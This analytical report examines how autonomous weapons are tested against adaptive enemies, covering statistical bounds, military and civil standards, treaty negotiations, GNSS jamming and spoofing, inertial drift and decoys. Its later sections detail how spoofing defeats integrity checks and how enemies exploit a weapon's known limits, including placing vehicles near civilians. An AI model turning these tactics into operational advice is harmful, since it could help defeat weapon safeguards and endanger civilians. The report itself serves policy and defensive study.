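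Both bounds require figures for the conditions of use. A robotaxi company has these in its driving logs, but an army preparing for war has to guess, and even a good guess goes out of date as battlefield conditions change. One remedy is to collect trials from real use. Davidovic and Regan (2023), in *AI Enabled Weapons and Just Preparation for War*, recommend rigorous testing followed by gradual fielding in "clearly defined operational envelopes". The army could then compare the first missions with the tests before using the weapon in harder conditions, although the enemy would be watching those missions too.

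### What an enemy does to the average

Suppose a weapon can meet twenty conditions, all equally likely in its tests. It fails 0.1 per cent of the time in nineteen of them and 40 per cent of the time in the twentieth, say a certain kind of smoke over wet ground. Its average failure rate is (19 × 0.1 + 40) / 20, or about 2.1 per cent.

Now suppose the enemy has the right smoke to create the bad condition in 80 per cent of encounters, and the other nineteen conditions share the remaining 20 per cent. The failure rate becomes 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 0.1, or about 32 per cent. The enemy has changed only how often each condition occurs, not the weapon or its failure rate in any of the twenty conditions.

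Both bounds hold, but the ratio bound is much more useful than the distance bound. The total variation distance is 0.75, so the distance bound allows a failure rate of up to 77 per cent. The bad condition is 16 times as common as it was in the tests, so the ratio bound allows up to about 34 per cent, which is close to the true figure.

In this example the testers would know about the smoke, because in 3,000 trials they would meet it about 150 times and record about 60 failures. A condition that hardly ever occurs unless someone creates it is more dangerous. Suppose the bad condition turns up by chance once in 20,000 encounters, and the weapon never fails otherwise. A test of 3,000 trials has a 94 per cent chance of ending without a failure. The rule of three would then give an upper bound of 0.1 per cent on the failure rate, which would be correct as long as nobody was trying to defeat the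 weapon. An enemy who could produce the condition 80 per cent of the time would still raise the rate to 32 per cent.

To exploit a bad condition, the enemy must know which one it is and have the means to produce it. An enemy who picked among the twenty conditions at random would leave the average at 2.1 per cent, but an adaptive adversary can learn which condition is bad by watching which attacks go wrong. The smoke must also help the enemy more than it hurts them, since it may blind their own gunners.

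Testers need to count missed targets and strikes on wrong targets separately, because a single failure rate mixes the two. An enemy usually wants the weapon to miss, and a missed tank is a military problem with little legal significance. The legal concern is strikes on civilians and other protected people. An enemy may cause these by accident while trying to save its tanks, or occasionally on purpose, for propaganda.

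An army could respond by excluding smoke from the weapon's operating envelope. The weapon would then fail in only 0.1 per cent of uses, but the enemy's smoke would keep it idle in 80 per cent of encounters. That would be a setback for the commander, though safer for any civilians nearby. The restriction would work only if the weapon or its operator could recognise the smoke.

Testers could instead establish a bound for each condition separately. That takes 3,000 clean trials in each of the twenty conditions, or 60,000 in all. They would need about 120,000 to have 95 per cent confidence in all twenty bounds at once. The vehicle-hunting drone, with its 480 combinations of conditions, would need 1.44 million trials for each type of vehicle. Scharre argues more generally that as a system grows more complex, it can interact with its environment in too many ways for anyone to verify its behaviour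 in all of them.

### Hazards and attackers

Engineers have long handled accidents and attacks in separate disciplines, with different methods and different ideas of proof.

Under MIL-STD-882E, the American military's standard for system safety, engineers list hazards, such as a fuel leak or a premature detonation, and grade each by severity and probability. The lowest probability grade short of eliminating the hazard is "improbable", which means a chance of less than one in a million over the life of an item. A matrix combines the two grades into a risk level, and higher levels need approval from more senior officials.

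Testing alone cannot support a claimed error rate of one in a million, because that would take three million trials without an error, so engineers multiply the error rates of separate sensors. If a weapon fires only when its radar and thermal camera agree, and each is wrong 0.1 per cent of the time, both are wrong together one time in a million. This holds only if the two errors are independent. An enemy can cause both at once with a decoy that has a metal reflector and a heater.

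The standard treats software differently. It grades a program by the severity of the harm it could cause and by how much control it has, and the grade determines how thoroughly engineers must analyse and test it. Software that controls a hazard without anyone being able to intervene is classed as "autonomous" and requires the most thorough work. This work is documented but doesn't produce a failure rate, so the standard provides no such figure for the part of an autonomous weapon that selects the target.

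ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles published in 2022, covers harm caused by a car that works as its designers intended, such as when its camera cannot tell a white lorry from a bright sky. Engineers sort driving scenarios into known and unknown, hazardous and harmless, then find and test more until few hazardous ones remain. This is probably the closest civilian parallel to testing a weapon's envelope, but the standard leaves cyber attacks to a separate document and excludes deliberate abuse of the car.

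Engineers often gather the results in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Because the argument applies only to that environment, a safety case needs something like an envelope. Its quality also depends on the people who write it. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because those involved assumed that the Nimrod was already safe.

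Security engineers begin by writing a threat model, which sets out who the attacker is, what it wants, what it knows about the system and what it can do. Then they look for the system's weakest point, because an attacker will exploit it however strong the rest is. They often employ a red team to attack the system before an enemy does. For the invented weapon, a safety engineer would report the average failure rate of 2.1 per cent, while a security engineer would report the rate in the worst condition the attacker can bring about, which is up to 40 per cent. Neither figure is enough for a weapon. For example, an army could harden a drone against every decoy its red team devises and still lose it in fog.

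### Attempts to join the two

William Young and Nancy Leveson developed STPA-Sec at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to analyse accidents and attacks together. It extends System-Theoretic Process Analysis, Leveson's safety method. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent and then map how people and computers control the system. For each command, they ask when it would be dangerous to give it, withhold it, give it too early or too late, or let it run too long.

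For a drone that hunts military radars, the command "attack" is dangerous if the radar belongs to a civilian airport. Analysts then list how this could happen. The drone's library may lack that type of airport radar, which would be an accident, or the enemy may have deliberately placed a transmitter that imitates a military radar beside the runway. A rule against any attack within five kilometres of an airport covers both cases, so the analysts need not know which is more likely.

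STPA-Sec produces rules of this kind, but it does not estimate how often the system will break them. It also cannot show that the list of causes is complete, because the list contains only the tricks that the analysts thought of. Testers can use a finished analysis to decide what to look for, but they still have to run the tests.

The SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, aims to build a model red team with the tools and skills to attack the AI in military ground and air vehicles under operational conditions. Much of the published research on such attacks was done in laboratories, so the red team would help commanders learn which attacks work on real equipment outdoors. A successful attack proves that the system has a weakness, but a failed campaign proves much less, because another team with more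 time or a different idea might have succeeded.

The US Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), on developmental test and evaluation, also combines the two approaches in its advice to developers. It lists adversarial testing alongside continuous testing and runtime assurance, and links the analysis of test data to quantified risks and to certifications for particular tasks. In runtime assurance, a simple monitor that engineers can check thoroughly watches a complicated program and takes over if the program is about to break a limit. Engineers then need to prove much less about the complicated program, but the monitor has to sense that the limit is near, and an enemy can attack its sensors too.

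### What the American directive demands

The main American policy on these weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Department of Defense first issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. It binds only the department and does not apply to mines. The 2023 version requires rigorous checks of hardware and software, followed by realistic tests during development and in operational trials. Together with training and doctrine, these checks and tests must provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will function as anticipated in realistic environments, against adaptive adversaries who take "realistic and practicable" countermeasures. The weapon must also complete its attacks within a time and area consistent with its commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or request further instructions.

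Scharre, who had led the working group behind the 2012 version, pointed out in his annotations for CNAS (2023) that the old text said such measures would "ensure" this performance, and that "provide sufficient confidence" is softer. The new wording is also more accurate, because no finite number of tests can ensure performance. But the directive does not quantify "sufficient". At 95 per cent confidence, 30 trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 10 per cent, while 3,000 show that it is below about 0.1 per cent.

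The 2012 version already mentioned adaptive adversaries. The 2023 version added the words about countermeasures, which serve as a short threat model. Under this wording, testers sensibly don't have to prepare for an enemy with unlimited powers, but the department has to decide which countermeasures are practicable, and that changes quickly in war. In early 2022, many observers saw the metal cages that some Russian crews had welded over their tank turrets as a joke. Within two years, cages were common on both sides in Ukraine.

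Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development begins and again before troops receive them. Guns that defend a ship or base under an operator's supervision are exempt, and the deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021), a study by the research organisation CNA, reported that nobody had yet proposed a weapon that required such a review. So in the directive's first nine years, senior officials never had to say what evidence about an adaptive adversary would satisfy them.

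Stumborg and colleagues wanted to make such policies testable. They drew 565 questions about risk from hundreds of documents, written by supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons, and proposed turning them into contract requirements and checklists for commanders. One of their 13 categories covers the adequacy of testing, which should represent the "depth, breadth, and complexity" of the expected environment as far as practicable. This gives a contractor something definite to deliver, but a list of questions has the same weakness as STPA-Sec, because an enemy can exploit a problem that nobody listed.

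### The dispute over "realistic" tests

Testing matters to diplomats partly because of legal review, in which a state checks whether it can lawfully use a new or modified weapon. An article in the American law and security publication Lawfare describes testing as a practical method for reviewing weapons that use AI. If reviewers rely on test results, the test conditions partly determine what they find lawful.

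The December 2025 draft by the CCW Group of Governmental Experts called for testing that included "realistic simulations of their use in operational environments". By the last week of talks, the word "realistic" had been removed. The UN machine transcript for 2 September 2026 records several attempts to restore or replace it. Australia wanted the word back, saying that realistic simulations give users confidence in the system and inform their judgment. Mexico agreed and said that tests should reflect the unpredictability of real combat. Ukraine supported the paragraph as it stood but said that simulations had to reproduce the actual circumstances of use.

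Others preferred looser wording. The United Kingdom argued that simulations may be unnecessary if a state can establish a weapon's performance by other means, and proposed "when necessary". Spain preferred to stop after "testing and evaluation" but could accept the chair's text. Singapore and Panama backed wording from the ICRC, and Mexico could accept its reference to representativeness. Utrecht University and the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security, speaking jointly as observers, regretted the removal of "variable" before "environments" because a state could then test in a narrow range of settings that did not match the weapon's actual use. They suggested "representative and anticipated".

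Each of these adjectives would affect a test of the invented weapon differently. "Realistic" concerns the quality of each trial, such as whether simulated smoke affects the sensors as real smoke does. "Representative" seems to mean that conditions should appear in the tests about as often as in use, which keeps the total variation distance small. "Variable" concerns how many different conditions the tests include. A test could satisfy all three and still give the bad condition one trial in twenty, and the tester would then report a failure rate of 2.1 per cent.

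None of the wordings proposed that afternoon mentions an opponent trying to defeat the weapon. Mexico's remark about combat came closest. Directive 3000.09 requires more on this point than the Geneva proposals did.

The next morning the chair circulated a revised draft that also changed the purpose of the tests. In the December draft, states were to ensure that people understood a weapon's capabilities, limitations and likely effects. The revision weakened this to "can be understood" because, as the chair explained in another United Nations transcript, understanding is difficult to ensure. A test report that nobody on the front line has read could meet that standard. The expert group's new mandate leaves time to add a reference to adaptive adversaries.

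### Which adversaries a test can cover

Sceptics argue that the enemy will look for whatever the testers missed. Defenders of operating envelopes reply that no enemy can do everything, and that red-team tests and safety margins bound what a limited enemy can achieve. Whether this reply succeeds depends on which enemy they mean.

Safety margins work well when physics or the enemy's own purpose restricts the enemy's choices. Aircraft makers show that a wing can bear one and a half times the greatest load they expect in service. The designers of a ship's defensive gun can similarly test against the fastest, lowest-flying and most closely spaced missiles the enemy is likely to have, and then go somewhat beyond, because an enemy who wants to hit the ship must send the missile towards it. This gives a usable bound on how many missiles get through, even against a skilled enemy, but not on how often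 the enemy can trick the gun into firing at something else.

Image-recognition software has a mathematical counterpart to the wing test. For some classifiers, engineers can prove that no change to an image below a certain size will alter the answer. The proof holds even against an attacker who knows the software perfectly, but only for changes within that limit. The limit is usually small, and a camouflage net over a tank changes the image far more.

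Red teams give a fair estimate of how a weapon will perform against an enemy who has not studied it. Such an enemy hides vehicles under nets, lays smoke and jams radio signals because these measures help against many weapons. A red team can copy them with similar equipment, and the rule of three then applies approximately, with each independent attempt as a trial. DOT&E recommends that the Pentagon invest in threat surrogates, the stand-ins for enemy equipment that such tests need.

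The risk from an enemy who captures and studies the weapon is much harder to bound. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a weapon has one serious flaw, and that a competent team has a 10 per cent chance of finding it in a week's work. A red team that works for ten weeks has a 35 per cent chance of missing it. An enemy with ten such teams working for ten weeks is almost certain to find it.

The rule of three gives a rough estimate of how long the red team would have to work. If it works for n weeks without finding a flaw, the chance of finding one in a given week is at most about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. An enemy who spends T weeks then has at most a 3T/n chance of success. To keep that to one in ten or less, the red team must spend at least 30 times as many weeks as the enemy will. The calculation assumes that the two sides are equally skilled and try similar things. The red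 team has the design documents and source code, while the enemy may have only wreckage, so one week of the red team's work may achieve as much as several of the enemy's. But the enemy starts work after the red team has stopped, and may have newer equipment and better ideas.

Red-team results are therefore a reasonable guide against an armed group with a few weeks and limited equipment, or against any enemy in the first days of a weapon's use, but a poor one against a state that recovers the weapon, has good engineers and fights for years. Even with a clean red-team record, a commander facing such a state would do better to plan for the worst condition it can create than for the average, and to ask whom the weapon might hit when it fails. For the invented weapon, the worst condition means a failure rate of up to 40 per cent.

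## How jamming stops a weapon from checking its own limits

Tests can establish how a weapon performs inside its operating envelope. During an attack, the weapon or its operator also has to confirm that it is still inside that envelope. The enemy can interfere with the instruments they use to do this, usually by spoofing or by jamming, which drowns out a signal.

Suppose the vehicle-hunting drone from the earlier sections must stay within a box of farmland five kilometres square, fly for no more than twenty minutes, and let an operator watch its video and call off an attack. To keep to those limits, the drone must know its position and the time, and it needs working sensors and a radio link.

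| What the drone needs | Effect of jamming | Effect of spoofing or deception | Can the drone detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | The satellite receiver gives no position | The receiver gives a wrong position | Jamming, almost always; spoofing, sometimes |
| Time | The receiver stops updating the clock | The clock jumps or slips | Yes, if the drone has a separate clock |
| Working sensors | Noise fills the radar, or glare blanks the camera | False echoes and decoys resemble real objects | Blinding, usually; deception, often not |
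| Link to the operator | Video and commands stop | False commands arrive, if the enemy can break the encryption | Jamming, at once; false commands, rarely |

Time is the easiest of the four to protect. Navigation satellites broadcast the time, so spoofing can shift a receiver's clock, and EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, lists time shifts among the common symptoms. But even a cheap quartz clock gains or loses only a second or two a day, so a drone that counts the minutes since launch on its own clock can keep to a twenty-minute limit whatever the enemy transmits.

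Sensors are harder to check, because a blinded camera and a camera pointing at an empty field both produce no detections. A designer can have the drone measure the contrast of its images or the background noise in its radar, and hold fire when the readings leave the range that testers recorded. These checks catch a jammed radar or a dusty lens, but not software that misses people in a sharp image. The thermal detectors described earlier missed more than half of the drones in their images even without interference.

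### What an aircraft's integrity check covers

A satellite receiver works out its position from the arrival times of signals sent from about 20,000 kilometres up. The signals are very faint when they arrive, with roughly the power of a 20-watt light bulb shining over the entire Earth (Jacobs, *GPS is getting jammed in the Strait of Hormuz*).

Pilots landing in cloud rely on satellite navigation signals, so civil aviation has a strict method for deciding when to distrust them. *Integrity* (2011), an entry in the online encyclopaedia Navipedia, defines the main terms. The alert limit is the largest position error allowed without an alarm. The time to alert is the longest permitted delay between the error going out of tolerance and the alarm. Regulators also set a maximum for the integrity risk, which is the probability that the error exceeds the alert limit.

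An aircraft in flight cannot measure its position error, because that would require knowing its true position. The receiver therefore calculates a protection level, a distance that the error should exceed no more often than the integrity risk allows. If the protection level exceeds the alert limit, the system signals that it is unavailable, even though the actual error may be only a few metres. EUSPA's *EGNOS Safety of Life (SoL) Service Definition Document* (2023), which covers Europe's system for correcting GPS, gives the international requirements for a precision approach to a runway: a horizontal alert limit of 40 metres, a time to alert of six seconds, and an integrity risk of two in ten million per approach.

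The drone could use the same method with looser numbers. Its designer might set a safety margin of 500 metres inside the edge of the box and use that distance as the alert limit. Whenever the protection level exceeded 500 metres, the drone would hold fire and turn back. This works against jamming because a receiver that has lost its satellites cannot calculate a protection level, and the drone can treat the missing value as an alarm.

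Spoofing can defeat the check because the protection level rests on assumptions about how errors normally arise. For receivers without a correction service, the aviation standard in Navipedia's entry describes the protection level as "not affected by actual measurements". It depends on the satellites' positions and the usual size of their errors. Receivers also test whether the satellite signals are consistent with one another, which exposes a single faulty satellite, but a full set of counterfeit signals may be highly consistent. The receiver then calculates a small protection level around a false position. Navipedia calls an error beyond the alert limit "hazardously misleading information" if the system still indicates that it is available.

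Two in ten million is therefore a safety figure in the sense of the previous section. It covers satellite faults and atmospheric disturbances, while EUSPA lists jamming and spoofing separately, among the service's limitations. Pilots, like the drone, can detect jamming more easily than spoofing. IATA, the airlines' trade association, reports in its *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) that crews typically notice jamming immediately, whereas spoofing can produce a false position without warning in the cockpit.

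Engineers have developed other ways to detect jamming and spoofing. Kriezis, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Monitoring Using Low-Cost COTS Receivers*, distinguished normal, jammed and spoofed conditions by combining measurements of signal quality and received power. They used cheap commercial receivers and data from open-air trials in Norway. EASA looks for aircraft whose successive positions imply a physically impossible speed. A false position that drifts slowly from the true one is harder to detect. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) describes a monitor that adds up small disagreements between a vehicle's satellite and inertial positions and can expose deviations of centimetres. The paper also cites attacks that manipulated positions calculated from both sources, and argues for comparing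 the reported movement with what the vehicle's cameras record.

A drone with these checks would detect much of the spoofing that airliners now miss. But trials test the checks against a red team, so a good result is weak evidence that they would work against an enemy who has captured the drone and studied them.

### How quickly an inertial system drifts

A drone that has lost or rejected its satellite signal can fall back on inertial navigation, which estimates position from onboard motion sensors and needs no outside signal. The manual chapter *Inertial Navigation* explains that the system measures acceleration and integrates it twice, first to get velocity and then to get distance from the starting point. Any error in the measured acceleration goes through both integrations.

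Suppose an accelerometer always reads too high by a constant amount b, called its bias. After a time t, the velocity calculated from its readings is wrong by b × t. Adding up that growing error over the same time gives a position error of ½ × b × t².

A bias of one thousandth of g (the acceleration due to gravity), or about 0.0098 metres per second squared, produces a position error of ½ × 0.0098 × 60², or about 18 metres, after one minute. The error grows with the square of time, so after ten minutes it is ½ × 0.0098 × 600², or about 1.8 kilometres. It reaches the drone's 500-metre margin after √(2 × 500 / 0.0098) seconds, which is about 320 seconds, or a little over five minutes.

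The designer could widen the margin, but that leaves the weapon less area to operate in. A 500-metre margin on every side of the box leaves 16 of its 25 square kilometres, and a 1.8-kilometre margin, enough for ten minutes without satellites, leaves about two. With better accelerometers, the time the weapon can go without satellites grows only with the square root of the improvement, so a sensor with a tenth of the bias would extend five minutes to about 17.

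These figures ignore errors in the drone's estimate of its tilt. An accelerometer responds to gravity as well as motion, so the computer needs to know which way is down to subtract gravity. *Educational Material* from VectorNav, which sells inertial sensors, shows that a small tilt error adds a matching fraction of g to the horizontal measurement. A tilt error of 0.06 degrees has the same effect as the bias in the example. The gyroscopes that track tilt also drift, so the tilt error grows during the flight. The bias itself also wanders, and *Customizable Stochastic High Fidelity Model of the Sensors and Camera* (2021) finds that this makes the spread of position errors grow faster than the square of time.

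Another VectorNav page, *What is an INS*, estimates total drift for four grades of sensor. The last column of the table shows when each grade's drift would reach 500 metres, interpolated from those estimates.

| Sensor grade | Error after 1 minute | Error after 10 minutes | 500 m margin lasts about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer, as in a phone | 400 m | 200 km | 1 minute |
| Industrial | 40 m | 20 km | 2½ minutes |
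| Tactical | 5 m | 2 km | 6 minutes |
| Navigation | 0.5 m | 100 m | 19 minutes |

Only the best grade covers most of the drone's twenty-minute flight, and it costs far more than a small drone. Other instruments can slow the drift. *An introduction to inertial navigation* (Woodman, 2007) showed that adding magnetometers, which sense the Earth's magnetic field, cut one low-cost system's average error after a minute from over 150 metres to about 5. Drift matters less on shorter flights, which is one reason to limit how long missions last.

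Satellite-guided shells and rockets were an early example of the problem. By Ukrainian assessments that became public in 2024, Russian jamming had cut the share of American Excalibur shells that hit their targets to below one in ten, and Ukraine had stopped using them in 2023. A person had chosen the coordinates for each of those shots, so the jamming mostly produced misses. When a weapon searches for its own targets, a position error shifts the whole area it searches. A drone may then hit an armoured vehicle, as its designers intended, but in a village outside the area that the commander assessed.

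### Finding the way by camera

A camera pointing downwards can limit the drift in two ways. The simpler one tracks how the ground moves from one image to the next to estimate the drone's speed. *GNSS-Denied Semi Direct Visual Navigation for Autonomous UAVs* (2022) compared this with inertial navigation alone in two scenarios without satellite signals. Air-data instruments kept altitude and ground speed within bounds, but horizontal position drifted. Adding the camera to the inertial system reduced the final position error to a fraction of its previous size. The remaining error still grows, because tracking the ground's movement does not show where on Earth the aircraft is.

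A drone can correct its position without satellites by matching its view to a stored map. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026) reports, citing a Ukrainian ministry, that drones compare roads, rivers and the shape of the land with satellite images loaded before the flight. Radio transmitters cannot jam this matching, and a successful match removes the accumulated error, however long the drone has been without satellites.

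But terrain matching has limits of its own. Low cloud, fog, smoke and darkness can hide the ground from an ordinary camera. Snow changes how fields look, and shelling destroys landmarks. Terrain matching is weakest over open sea and empty desert, which have few or no landmarks. A drone may also match its view to the wrong village or river bend and calculate a precise but false position, much as it would under spoofing.

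Designers must then decide what a lost drone should do. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine's Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes a drone from the company KrattWorks that can look for patterns such as crossroads when it loses its place. According to the company's representative, it can then return home or fly on through the jammed area until the satellite signal comes back. Flying on makes sense for a reconnaissance drone. But a weapon that picks its own targets stays within its limits while flying on only if it cannot fire until it has recovered its position. Under that rule, the enemy can protect a column of tanks by jamming alone, unless the drone can still work out its position from its camera.

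### The Baltic, the Gulf and what recovered

Civil aviation offers the best public measurements of how common interference has become. IATA's records, which come from aircraft, show GPS signal losses roughly doubling from 28.1 per thousand flights in 2021 to a provisional 57.1 in 2025. Spoofing incidents rose 193 per cent between 2023 and 2025, and jamming incidents rose 67 per cent, according to Avi-Go's *GPS Spoofing in Aviation Surged 193% Between 2023 and 2025*, which summarises IATA's annual safety report.

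GNSS interference disrupted nearly 123,000 flights around the Baltic between January and April 2025. GPS World's *123,000 flights disrupted by GNSS jamming* takes the figure from a report by Sweden and five neighbouring countries, which traced the interference to Russian sites including Kaliningrad and St Petersburg. In April, the interference affected more than 27 per cent of flights in the region. EASA's list of the worst-affected airspace for the week to 25 November 2026 still included Warsaw, Helsinki, Tallinn and Riga, along with the Emirates, Baghdad and Tehran.

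Pilots can fall back on other instruments, ground beacons and controllers, so most of these flights landed normally, but their satellite receivers did not always recover. ICAO (2026), the United Nations' aviation body, presented an analysis of 397 transatlantic flights that met spoofing over the Black Sea. About 74 per cent broadcast a good position again once they had left the area. About 10 per cent were still broadcasting the lowest possible quality rating, which means an uncertainty of more than 20 nautical miles, when they reached the Atlantic on the far side of Europe.

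IATA likewise found, in a sample of about 370,000 flights, that recovery often takes more than 30 minutes. The example drone would have finished its mission by then. Weapons may do better than airliners, because airlines replace equipment slowly and military receivers can use encrypted signals that are much harder to counterfeit. However, encryption does not prevent jamming.

Ships in the Gulf have faced worse interference. Analysts cited in The Insider's *At least 1,000 civilian ships in the Persian Gulf* said that at least 1,000 ships had had navigation problems there since 28 February 2026, with signs of spoofing. Tracking maps showed ships' routes crossing land. An expert told a British parliamentary hearing that by June interference was affecting 970 ships a day in the Strait of Hormuz, according to The National's *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming*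 (2026). That article blames Iran, but The Insider's analysts thought other coastal states might be contributing, and Jacobs suggests that American forces may also be jamming to shield their bases from satellite-guided weapons. Much of the disruption to shipping may be a side effect of defences against weapons.

Spoofing can also mislead an autonomous weapon at sea about which ships are nearby, even if the weapon's own navigation is perfect. Merchant ships broadcast positions from their satellite receivers, and a weapon whose limits forbid attacks near civilian ships might rely on those broadcasts. When the receivers are spoofed, the broadcasts show ships where there are none and leave real ones unmarked.

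Ships mostly counter jamming with old methods. Britain's coastguard agency has told companies to make sure ships can navigate without GPS, and crews are practising with charts and maps. Armies can also fall back on older methods. Major General Paul Tedman, a former head of UK Space Command, told the hearing that British forces would always be ready to fight without satellites but would not be efficient, because 3,000 systems in an army brigade depend on them.

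### When the link to the operator fails

Fourth, the drone needs a link through which a person can intervene. The ICRC wants new law to require "timely intervention and deactivation" and, where necessary, self-destruction. A timer can trigger self-destruction, but intervention needs a working link unless the operator sits beside the weapon, as a ship's gun crew does.

Losing the link is the easiest failure for a drone to detect, because the commands stop. A rule that the drone may strike only while the link holds is therefore simple to write and enforce, at least until an enemy learns to counterfeit commands. But an army under heavy jamming has strong reasons to drop this rule, since it lets the enemy prevent strikes by jamming the link.

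Jamming has pushed armies in Ukraine towards AI guidance. A Ukrainian official said in 2024 that the hit rate of most units flying small piloted drones had fallen to between 30 and 50 per cent, and to as low as 10 per cent for new pilots, mainly because of jamming. The same official predicted hit rates of around 80 per cent with AI guidance, The Christian Science Monitor reported. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a pilot describes a strike at 20 kilometres on what appeared to be a Russian tank, and says his unit could not have hit it without the additional guidance. According to Trench Art, the technology spread widely among short-range drones in 2025 and reached longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026.

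No one has published an independent count of hit rates that would test the official's prediction. Most of the evidence comes from pilots, officials and manufacturers, who see the successes and have reasons to publicise them. This evidence does support the narrower claim that drones now complete attacks after jamming has cut their link.

Most of these drones are not autonomous weapons, because a person still picks the target. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum* describes the TFL-1, a Ukrainian guidance module. Once a human has chosen the target, the module can carry on by itself if the link fails. The developers of Russia's Tyuvik drone, cited in the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, say it also strikes after an operator has determined the target. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current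 Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* calls fully autonomous warfare an aspiration and says human oversight remains critical in strike decisions.

The longer a drone flies without a link, the more the situation can change between the operator's choice of target and the strike. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets* (2026) describes drones that hold a lock on vehicles or people over the last several hundred metres. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers 500 metres in 18 seconds. A civilian could still walk into the blast area, or the lock could slip to another vehicle, but the operator's judgment is only seconds old. If jamming covers 20 kilometres, the same drone flies for 12 minutes without a link, and the operator has to choose the target from old information or leave the choice to the software.

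That second option needs few new parts, because software that can follow a tank through smoke and changing angles already has some of the abilities needed to find one. Euromaidan Press describes long-range Ukrainian drones whose software identifies military equipment in live video during the final approach.

A drone can resist jamming without being autonomous. Since 2024 both sides in Ukraine have flown drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which carries video and commands and which a radio jammer cannot affect. The cable adds weight, limits range and can snag on trees, but the operator keeps control until impact. The pressure towards autonomy is greatest for long-range weapons, which also drift furthest once they lose their satellite signal.

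The enemy may jam navigation and the operator's link together, since both depend on radio. The drone then loses both its most accurate way to check that it is still inside its box and the operator who might have recognised the wrong village on the screen. An army can guard against this by requiring the drone to hold fire whenever it loses both, and to crash or self-destruct on ground that the commander assessed before launch. With tactical-grade sensors and no usable camera view, the drone has about six minutes to reach that ground before its position error uses up its 500-metre margin.

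## How adversaries exploit a weapon's known limits

Jamming deprives a weapon of information. An enemy who understands the weapon can instead leave its sensors working and give them something misleading to detect. Operating envelopes help such an enemy because they consist largely of rules about when to fire, hold fire and shut down.

Suppose the vehicle-hunting drone strikes armoured vehicles inside its box of farmland but holds fire when its camera shows people within 50 metres of one. The enemy can learn these limits without seeing any source code. Tank crews notice which vehicles survive, engineers take apart drones that failed to explode, and manufacturers advertise what their products recognise. A government may publish some of the limits to reassure other states.

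An enemy who knows a drone's limits can use them to avoid attack, for example by keeping tanks outside the area where the drone may strike, covering them so they no longer match the target profile, or parking them beside civilians queuing for bread. The enemy can also lure drones into attacking dummy tanks that cost less than the munitions used on them. A third tactic is to steer a drone towards the wrong target, such as a vehicle on its own side or a bus whose destruction would discredit the army that launched the drone. Avoidance and waste mainly lose the drone's owner money and opportunities. Steering can kill people whom the law protects, and there is less public evidence about it than about the other two.

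### Decoys and disguises in the field

During NATO's 1999 air campaign against Serbia, Serbian radar crews knew that American HARM missiles home on radar emissions, so they transmitted only briefly to avoid them. Benjamin Lambeth's RAND study, *NATO's Air War for Kosovo* (2001), reports that NATO fired more than 700 HARMs but could confirm the destruction of only a few of Serbia's mobile SA-6 missile batteries. The tactic also limited Serbia's own defences, because a silent radar cannot guide a missile. In 78 days the Serbs shot down only two crewed NATO aircraft.

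Serbian troops also built dummies. In May 2000 Newsweek described fake guns made of logs on old truck wheels and a fake missile launcher covered in the metal-lined paper used for milk cartons. The magazine also reported that an unpublished US Air Force investigation had verified the destruction of only 14 tanks, 18 armoured personnel carriers and 20 artillery pieces. NATO's commander, General Wesley Clark, had announced hits on 93 tanks, 153 armoured personnel carriers and 389 artillery pieces and mortars. The two counts used different evidence, and Serbian forces could have towed away some wrecks before investigators arrived. Neither count shows how many bombs fell on dummies, so they can't confirm the popular story that wooden tanks defeated the air campaign.

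The war in Ukraine has produced many more decoys. In August 2022 the Washington Post reported that wooden copies of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian Kalibr cruise missiles in a few weeks. The figure came from a senior Ukrainian official, and nobody has confirmed it independently. Russia also uses decoys against Ukrainian air defences. The Associated Press reported in November 2024 that more than half of the drones then flying at Ukraine were unarmed, citing a person familiar with Russian production and a Ukrainian electronics specialist.

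People picked the targets in nearly all of these cases. Two other stories do concern machine recognition, and each rests on one official's account.

Since the summer of 2023, satellite images have shown Russian bombers parked with car tyres on their wings. Observers first guessed that the tyres were there to absorb drone blasts. In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said such tyres make it hard for image-recognition software to identify an aircraft, according to the defence news site The War Zone. Moore did not cite a test, and Russia has not explained the tyres. When Ukrainian drones hit bombers on several airfields in June 2025, some of the aircraft had tyres on them, but people were steering the drones, so the raid is little evidence of whether tyres confuse image-recognition software.

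The other story comes from Scharre's 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*. Phil Root, a DARPA official, told him that engineers had spent several days training a detection system on US Marines, then challenged eight Marines to touch it undetected. All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one walked up dressed as a fir tree. No public test report appears to give the date, the sensor or the number of attempts. The account is plausible, because a detector trained only on walking people could easily fail to recognise someone somersaulting. But the Marines had spent days with the system before trying to beat it, and it was an experimental detector, not a finished weapon.

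### Measured attacks on image recognition

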